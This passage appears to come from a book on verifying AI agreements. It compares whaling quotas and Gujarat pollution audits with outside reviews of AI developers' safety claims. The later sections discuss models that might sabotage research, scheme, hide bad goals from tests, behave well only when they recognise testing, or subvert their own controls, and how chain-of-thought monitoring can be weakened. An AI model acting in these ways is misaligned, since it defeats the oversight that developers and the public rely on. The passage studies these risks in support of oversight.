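Scientists spent the next eight years developing a rule that would work with poor information. Five teams proposed competing versions, and the Scientific Committee chose Justin Cooke's in 1991, according to a manual from the Norwegian Computing Center. His catch limit algorithm became the core of the Revised Management Procedure. It works in five steps.

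1. Scientists enter two kinds of data, the history of catches from the stock and estimates of its present size. The estimates come from surveys in which observers sail along planned routes and count the whales they see. Each estimate needs a margin of error. The procedure ignores the age readings and catch rates that earlier committees had argued about.

2. A simple population model represents the stock. It has three unknowns, namely how fast the stock can grow, what share of its original size remains, and whether the surveys systematically count too many or too few whales. At the start, every value within a wide range is equally likely. The remaining share, for instance, could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

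3. The computer compares combinations of these values with the surveys and gives more weight to those that fit. It deliberately learns more slowly than standard statistics would, so that one lucky count can't raise the limit much.

4. For each combination, it calculates a catch:

   catch = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

P is the current number of whales, D is the share of the original stock that remains, and μ measures how fast the stock can grow, between 0 and 5 percent a year. If D is 0.54 or less, the catch is zero.

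5. The result is a range of possible catches, some more likely than others. The official limit is the value with about 41 percent of the probability below it, slightly under the middle.

The limit then applies for several years. If nobody completes a new survey within eight years of the last one, the limit falls by a fifth each year until it reaches zero.

### Testing the rule on simulated whales

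The scientists tested the procedure on a computer because a real trial would have taken a century. Cooke (1999) describes the method in *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms*. A program creates an artificial stock, and the tester knows its true size but doesn't give it to the algorithm. Each simulated year, the program generates data with random errors, the algorithm uses those data to set a catch limit, and the simulated hunters take their catch. Cooke argues that judging a whole procedure this way makes more sense than judging a single year's limit, because the risk of this year's catch depends on how people will set later limits.

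The scientists also tested the algorithm in simulations that deliberately violated its assumptions. In some trials, true catches had been twice those recorded, or surveys overcounted the whales by 50%. In others, an epidemic killed half of the stock, or the number of whales the ocean could support gradually fell by half. Each trial simulated a hundred years, and the scientists rejected versions of the algorithm that let stocks fall too far. They tested for many possible errors, though they could include only those that somebody had thought of.

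A more cautious version of the procedure protects more whales but allows smaller catches. A simulation can't determine the right balance, so the Commission chose it. In a standard trial with a slow-growing stock, the version it chose would typically leave the stock at 72 percent of its original size after a century. Members made this choice before they knew what catch limit the procedure would give for any real stock, which made it harder for them to pick a version that gave the limits they wanted.

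### Making uncertainty expensive

For example, a stock might have originally had 100,000 whales, be able to grow at a μ of 2 percent, and have a best estimate of 70 percent remaining. If that estimate were exact, the limit would be 3 × 0.02 × (0.70 − 0.54) × 70,000, or 672 whales a year. In the procedure's model, such a stock would add about 1,010 whales a year, so it would still grow despite the catch.

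Now suppose, for simplicity, that the only uncertainty is a margin of error around the 70 percent. If the distribution is a bell curve, the 41st percentile is slightly below the best estimate, and it falls further as the margin widens.

| Margin of error around 70 percent | Share used to set the limit | Catch limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 percent | 672 |
| ±10 points | 68.9 percent | 614 |
| ±20 points | 67.7 percent | 558 |
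| ±30 points | 66.6 percent | 503 |

The best estimate is the same in every row, but whalers with the worst survey lose a quarter of their catch. They would lose more in the full procedure, because the pessimistic starting assumptions have more influence when the data are weak. With no survey at all, every remaining share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so there is a 54 percent chance that the stock is too small to hunt. The catch limit is set at the 41st percentile of the range of possible limits, so it is zero.

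In the 1950s Slijper argued that the evidence was insufficient, and his country's fleet kept its quota. Under the Revised Management Procedure, the same argument would have reduced the fleet's catch, and whalers who wanted more would have had to pay for better surveys. Norway uses a version of the procedure and surveys its minke whales in six-year cycles.

The same principle could remove a perverse incentive in AI testing, where a party that fears an unclear result has a reason to test as little as possible. Suppose training may continue only if the evidence shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate of successful intrusions is below 25 percent. Party B from the first section had three successes in 20 attempts, so its true rate could be as high as 34 percent and it must stop. If B runs 200 attempts and succeeds in 30, the observed rate is the same, but the true rate is unlikely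 to exceed 20 percent and B may continue, which gives it a reason to test more.

The parties would still have to settle beforehand whether an attempt counts if the program was restarted. They could test the rule on simulated results, for instance ones in which graders wrongly record one success in ten as a failure. They might also set criteria for resuming AI development after a halt in advance the same way. But simulations of an AI rule would be less reliable than those for whale quotas, because the whale scientists had a reasonable model of how populations grow, and nobody has an equally good model of how test scores relate to the harm an AI system could do.

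### Why the Commission never used it

The International Whaling Commission adopted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial quota. Philip Hammond, chair of the Scientific Committee, had resigned in 1993 in protest at the delay. Members had decided that the procedure would take effect only as part of a wider scheme covering inspection and enforcement. A 1998 Commission resolution still listed parts of that scheme as unfinished, and the members never completed it. The committee's specialists were still refining the procedure in 2017.

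Some of the remaining disputes were practical, such as who would pay for observers, but the main one was whether people should hunt whales at all. Many members had come to regard commercial whaling as cruel and unnecessary, so a procedure for calculating catches that wouldn't endanger a stock gave them no reason to allow it. Others doubted, with good reason given the history, that anyone could police whaling. It looked to Japan and Norway as if the opponents had demanded a safe formula and then refused to use it.

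Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection to the halt, and it sets its own limits. Holt reports that when the procedure gave smaller numbers than the industry wanted, Norway adjusted it and nearly doubled the quota. The adjustment lowered the target for the share of the stock remaining after a century. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder tested variants for this purpose at the Norwegian Computing Center, because the usual setting could not produce targets below 70 percent. A lower target may be defensible, but a party that can change the formula after seeing the result is no longer bound by a rule fixed in advance.

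In September 2018, the Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan left the Commission in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It says it calculates its catch limits using the Commission's procedure.

### The secret Soviet catches

In 1993 Russian scientists revealed that the Soviet Union had falsified its Antarctic catch records for decades. Its fleets had killed nearly 3,000 right whales, which the convention fully protected. They had also taken more than 48,000 humpbacks in the southern hemisphere and reported about 2,700. By Holt's figures, the true Soviet share of the Antarctic catch reached almost 60 percent in 1969/70, when the official quota was 36 percent.

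The Commission's statistical bureau closed each season when reported catches approached the limit. The Soviet factory ship *Slava* exploited this rule by over-reporting its catch until the season was nearly over. The bureau then announced an early closure, and other fleets stopped while the Soviet boats went on hunting.

Every factory ship carried inspectors, but the government whose flag it flew appointed and paid them. Norway proposed in 1955 that the Commission place foreign observers on board. The whaling countries agreed on a plan in 1963, but the Soviet Union made its consent conditional on a larger quota and on rules for whaling stations on land. Observers did not sail until the 1972/73 season. Japanese company officials had known about the false reports because their refrigerated ships collected meat from the Soviet fleet at sea. Japan was buying that meat, which gave them a reason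 to keep quiet.

The outside scientists of the 1960s could not correct for whales missing from the records. The Revised Management Procedure would be vulnerable to the same gaps, because it also uses past catches. Suppose surveys find 50,000 whales and the records show 25,000 killed. Ignoring births and natural deaths, the stock began at 75,000 and is now at 67 percent of that level, so with a μ of 2 percent whalers may take 380 a year. If the true kill was 50,000, the stock began at 100,000 and is now at 50 percent, so they should take none.

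The surveys limit the damage from false catch reports, because scientists can count living whales without relying on the whalers. If the first limit is too high, later counts will show fewer whales than the model predicted, and the limit will fall. In simulations, the procedure still protected the stock when records showed only half of the true catch. The designers did not test what would happen if a fleet hid a much larger share of its catch from a single stock.

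## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the reviewer

The inspectors on Soviet whaling ships worked for the Soviet government, and the false catch reports continued for decades. Nobody knows whether the inspectors would have behaved differently under another employer. Economists tested the effect of such a change on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat is one of India's main industrial states and has some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1995 farmers there sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, an organisation that supported the later experiment. In response, the state's High Court ordered the more polluting factories to have an outside audit every year.

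### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. As safeguards, the court barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

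Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. An auditor known for lenient reports was also more likely to be hired again. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable, and the state pollution board gave the reports little more than a formal review.

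The problem is clearest in the readings for dust from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7 percent above it. A second team measured the same chimneys and found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit.

Part of this gap could reflect a real difference in emissions, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. But that wouldn't explain why so many readings were just below the limit. The second team also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. This suggests that some auditors wrote down a passing number without measuring anything, even where an accurate reading would have made the plant look better.

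### The experiment

The board and the economists took all 473 plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, that were subject to these audits. They put a random half under a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
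- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The accuracy score was the average difference between an auditor's readings and the repeat readings. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel in an average, so auditors risked their bonus much more by consistently underreporting pollution than by being imprecise.

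The 20 percent chance of a repeat measurement added up because each auditor made many visits. If the checks were independent and an auditor falsified the results of ten visits, the colleges had an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of rechecking at least one of them.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old system. Across all pollutants, auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, the figure was about 5 percent, or roughly 80 percent lower.

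The new system did not end false reporting. For chimney dust, auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found:

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better auditors volunteering for the new system.

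It also suggests that much of the misreporting was deliberate. In the valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues, advisers still favoured their clients in private estimates that they were paid to get right. Unlike those advisers, an auditor who invents a reading doesn't believe it, and can stop as soon as honest reporting pays better.

About six months after the last audits, the economists surveyed pollution at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, J-PAL, reports this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants. But nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also made the difference larger. When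 Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. They had the most reason to do so, since the board punished large violations far more often than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest audits thus reduced pollution mainly where the board was already willing to punish what the auditors found.

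### Which part made the difference?

The experiment can't show the effect of each part of the new system, because every plant under that system got the whole package. The economists had only 473 plants, too few to test each part separately.

The researchers had some evidence on the bonus because it began only in the second year. The pollution reported by auditors under the new system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The bonus may have made auditors more honest, but it was not assigned at random, and something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for the repeat measurements is weaker. By the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently been checked were also reporting more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they had begun to expect checks there too.

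Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, repeat checks do little, because auditors known for leniency still win business. If nobody repeats the measurements, an assigned auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. And if the fee doesn't cover the work, even an honest auditor has a reason to skip some of it. This reasoning seems right, but the experiment did not test it.

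### Random auditors, targeted inspections

The board also sent its own inspectors to plants. In a second experiment in Gujarat, run at the same time, the economists roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants, but compliance barely improved.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) explain why in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and visited those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. They estimated that an inspection the board had chosen reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the board had poor information about pollution.

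Random selection therefore helped when used to assign auditors but was wasteful when used to choose which plants to inspect. Dresher's inspector had to choose unpredictably among unexplained tremors because they all looked alike, whereas Gujarat's inspectors already had a fair idea of which plants were the worst polluters. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could likewise use intelligence to choose most sites. But the targeted country might see this as harassment or a cover for spying, so the parties might want to select some sites by lot even if those visits find less.

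### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit system, had to approve any change and did not do so until 2015. Since then, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, and auditors have received a fixed fee.

J-PAL describes this as an expansion of the tested reforms. 3ie adds that the repeat on-site measurements had not begun by 2019, when board officials were reviewing the reports themselves. A former official said that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. If Duflo and colleagues are right about how the reforms work together, Gujarat left out the part that makes bribery risky, which is the repeat measurements.

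India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined the pollution audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, notes that the pollution auditors' chimney readings did not match those from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors. The chapter doesn't give the size or direction of the mismatch, so it is unclear whether the auditors understated pollution. Many of the units were large works such as power stations and refineries, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants. The audit reports were not public, so outsiders could not check them for suspicious patterns.

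The board had also become less able to act on what auditors found. The state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of industrial permits the board had to oversee more than tripled, while the samples it analysed rose by only a quarter. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2013 comparison since the reform went statewide, so it is unclear how much of the gain in honesty lasted.

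Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model but did not adopt it. In 2025 the national government issued its own audit rules. A summary by the legal information site TaxTMI describes random allocation of auditors, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors to check their own compliance. The rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to the companies they audit but leave fees to later guidelines, so more than a decade after the experiment, the government had still not settled who should pay the auditor.

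In Surat, the board now relies more on instruments that send live readings of factories' dust emissions. Some factories trade pollution permits based on those readings. J-PAL reports that the trading plants emit 20 to 30 percent less than similar plants under the ordinary rules.

### What carries over to AI agreements

Random assignment and pooled payment should be the easiest parts to copy. The parties could pay into a common fund and assign approved reviewers to developers by lot. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. The same audit firms in Gujarat were more honest when plants couldn't choose or dismiss them, so an agreement probably gains more by protecting reviewers from dismissal than by searching for exceptionally honest ones.

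This should also reduce motivated reading, but the Gujarat results can't confirm that, because those auditors mostly seem to have known their numbers were wrong.

The plants also had a regulator that could cut off their electricity, while the United States and China have no such regulator above them. There were dozens of audit firms to choose from in Gujarat, but few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and a lottery among three reviewers offers little protection if two of them hope to work for the developer later. Reviewers would also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial audits, although longer assignments also give the two sides more time to become friendly.

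Repeat measurement would work well for a limit on training compute, because a second team can recount the operations in a developer's logs, much as an engineering college can put another probe in a chimney. But at Gujarat's recheck rate of 20 percent, a reviewer who writes only two reports a year would have a 36 percent chance (1 − 0.8²) of facing a recheck that year. With so few reports, the parties could recheck them all.

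Judgments about danger are much harder to recheck. Party B's model broke into a protected network in three of twenty attempts. A second team could rerun the test and see whether it got a similar number, but it could not measure whether a success should count if an engineer had restarted the program halfway through. For a whole safety case, a second reviewer can offer only another opinion, and two reviewers who share a mistaken assumption will reach the same wrong conclusion.

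A bonus for accuracy could do harm here. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a model is dangerous, but expects three in four colleagues to clear it. If the bonus depends on matching a second reviewer, the reviewer is more likely to earn it by clearing the model. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges took their readings with an instrument, so an auditor could best match them by measuring properly.

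Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, engineers could train a hidden dangerous ability into a test model and give it to reviewers along with real models. The parties would know the right answer for some reviews and could pay for accuracy on those. They would learn which reviewers find and report the kinds of danger engineers know how to plant, but a real model might be dangerous in a way nobody had thought of.

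## Outside review of AI developers' safety claims

Someone who reviews an AI developer's safety claims mostly has to read an argument, ask for the evidence behind it and decide whether the conclusion follows, whereas Gujarat's pollution auditors had instruments to read. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's claims this way several times with the company's cooperation. A team of safety specialists has reviewed Google DeepMind's claims with very little cooperation from the company. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let reviewers work inside the companies, largely on terms the companies set.

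### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a practice report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own against its developer's wishes in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research. The report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk from the company's models of that summer was very low but not negligible.

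According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the full risk report, including passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, and a critical review by one of the company's own teams. They also received sample data from its tests. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its verdict would depend. One was that Anthropic had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Reviewers rely on this reasoning to see what a model is trying to do, and it becomes less informative if training has taught the model what not to write.

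Anthropic replied that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody seems to have lied. People at Anthropic had misunderstood one another about how the model was trained, and the convenient answer went uncorrected until an outsider followed up. A fine for false statements would not have corrected the mistake, because the company didn't know it had made one.

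METR was less able to catch a deliberate falsehood. It asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account matched the company's, but a single interview would probably not have exposed a falsehood that only a few employees knew about. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model than into earlier ones. It acknowledged that it had to take many answers on trust, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

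METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that the model might reason towards bad ends without showing it in its written reasoning. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems. Anthropic fixed many of them, and the published review lists three significant and nine minor ones.

### Sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR asked more than two dozen follow-up questions about it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found the evidence clearly presented but saw significant problems with the reasoning behind several claims. It also declined to endorse one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought Anthropic had not examined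 closely enough whether the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of its own staff, in which none of 16 people believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic used this result to decide that the model was below the lower of its two thresholds for AI research.

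METR pointed out that the staff had first answered differently. Three had said that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic asked those five again, and all of them changed their answers. METR thought that being asked again might have pressured them.

The five who said the model could do the job may have misread the question. But METR mentions no similar follow-up with the 11 who gave the convenient answer, that it couldn't, and checking only one side biases a result even if every correction is right. If one answer in five was a mistake, checking everyone would turn one "yes" into a "no" and about two "noes" into "yeses". That would leave six people who thought the model could do the job, whereas checking only the "yeses" would leave four. Kunda found that people look harder for faults in evidence they dislike, and a company can do the same without anyone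 intending it.

METR (2026) found a related problem in Anthropic's Risk Report of the same month. In the section on AI that automates research, the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion, and said that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

The May review agreed anyway, because of what had happened since Opus 4.6 went on sale about three months earlier. METR had run its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field of research. The sabotage review in March had relied on similar evidence. METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a serious incident.

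Reviewers under an AI agreement would often lack this kind of evidence. If the parties want a ruling before a model is trained or released, reviewers can judge only the developer's argument and the results of any tests they can run themselves. In May METR found the argument inadequate, so a rule that put the burden of proof on the developer would have stopped a release that METR in hindsight considered safe. The release would have gone ahead if the burden had been on the reviewer, but so would the release of a dangerous model with an equally weak argument.

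### Checking an argument and building one

METR distinguishes reviews like these from an assessment in which outsiders build their own case for or against a model's safety. In a review, the developer chooses which dangers to discuss and what evidence to offer. The reviewer can find flaws in the developer's argument, but may never think of a danger that the developer left out.

A reviewer who returns every year can notice some omissions. Anthropic's 2025 report relied on an explicit assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The 2026 report omitted this assumption. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, because the argument about sabotage at other companies would be much weaker without it.

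METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR chose the question and could compare the companies with one another, but it still needed them to grant access. According to METR, the companies did not require it to remove anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

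### A safety case for Gemini

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer does not share. The company's researchers did not try to show that the model had good aims, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They argued that it lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming, in two steps:

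- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as good at acting covertly as the most skilled humans, and would also need basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and what circumstances it is in.
- In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they are. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

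The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method from engineering fields where failures can kill people. A reviewer breaks a safety case into claims, the evidence for each claim, and the argument that connects them, then looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons a step might be wrong. Confidence in a claim is justified when no remaining credible defeater could change the conclusion.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone, so that nobody's opinion would influence the others. The team then worked out for itself how an AI model might cause severe harm at Google and compared the results with DeepMind's argument. It also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the case did not justify using the model.

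The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. As an illustration, suppose a model without great stealth fails a set of tests 95 percent of the time and a model with great stealth fails them only 5 percent of the time. A failure should then move a reader from even odds to 95 percent confidence that the model lacks great stealth. If the tests are so narrow that a stealthy model would fail half the time too, the same failure justifies only 66 percent confidence. Barrett and colleagues thought real figures would be too subjective and used labels such as "weak" and "moderate". They found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly at those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, which was that the model would lack the abilities in real use.

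### What was missing

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and its researchers had written in another paper that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers replied that nobody can check a claim whose main term is undefined, so they adopted their own definition. They counted harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

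The reviewers also could not tell where the model would be used. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to release the model or had written it as a research exercise.

The first step of DeepMind's argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm at a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. Barrett and colleagues' most interesting objection is to this step, and they offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In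 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike clearly counts. Both incidents were also accidents, and DeepMind could answer that its argument was about deliberate harm. That answer is only partly convincing, because ordinary controls that missed such a large mistake might not have caught the same change made on purpose. DeepMind had supported the premise with only a short analogy, although the rest of its argument depends on it.

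DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, but the review includes some points it might make in its defense. The reviewers praised the company for publishing the case, called the case unusually explicit about its weak points, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. They also judged the case by the standard for a decision to deploy a system, which would be too strict if the case was only research.

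Barrett and colleagues say they aimed to show that the system was not safe, to counter the bias of the people who wrote the case. This is a sensible division of labour, but it gives the reviewers a bias of their own. In Spamann's classroom exercise, spending less than an hour in a role shifted law students' predictions. An agreement that uses such critics should therefore have someone else judge between the case and the criticism.

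The reviewers could not question DeepMind, so they couldn't tell whether some of the missing material existed but was unpublished, and they spent part of their time reconstructing it. METR could question Anthropic, and it dropped several objections after Anthropic answered privately. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable of covert sabotage than it was. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

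### Four levels of assurance

Readers of a review need to know how much the reviewer had to take on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. At level 1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and protects its models from theft. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

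The proposal recommends level 1 for all developers of the most capable models, and level 2 soon for the few in the lead. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. In an agreement between rivals, reviewers at the lower levels can correct a party that misreads its evidence in good faith, as METR did with the answer about training. But a party that is hiding a breach can defeat these reviewers, so the other parties would still need inspectors and intelligence services to find the breach.

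At the higher levels, auditors might examine a model's inner workings, training records and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. A company could protect secrets by showing some material only to a few auditors on its premises. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true, because developers change their systems constantly. The company would have a chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions.

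Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to having audited companies pay their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A separate body, modeled on the American board that supervises the auditors of public companies, would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

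The contributors include people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of work and would gain from a larger market for it. That is a reason for some caution about the claim that developers need far more auditing. It doesn't weaken the case for stricter rules on auditors, because those rules would bind the same groups.

### Reviewers inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he committed to bringing outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers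 are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but did not specify who would pay the auditor, what the auditor would see or to whom it would report.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would not count as independent by that standard, because a harsh finding could cost it far more money than the evaluation contract is worth.

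METR followed on 15 October. Six of its staff received laptops, desks and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Earlier in the year Anthropic could still veto METR's reviews, although it never did. Evaluators on the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

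OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group says that it will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The terms differ noticeably from METR's at Anthropic:

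| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff; with others, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
| Removing text before publication | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
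| Using what staff say | No special condition announced | OpenAI must confirm it, or Apollo must establish it independently |
| Explaining what is missing | Allowed | Allowed |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the investigations but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. That seems right, because someone who can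 speak only to people on a list has less access than an employee.

The other three have narrower tasks. METR will look at alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and at monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for this work is its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it is closer to consulting than to review.

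Of the five questions, these programmes do best on access. Both companies chose their own reviewers and could presumably decline to renew them. Neither seems to have defined in advance what result would count as failure. Apollo will test four stated claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and will report which questions it couldn't answer. But the published terms don't appear to specify which side unclear evidence would count against. An adverse finding leads to publication and any embarrassment that results. Neither company appears to have promised to stop training or withdraw a model if an embedded reviewer calls for it, and the White House accord has no legal force.

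Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions, but the company can change those conditions, as it has done with its threshold for AI research.

### Six people and a very large company

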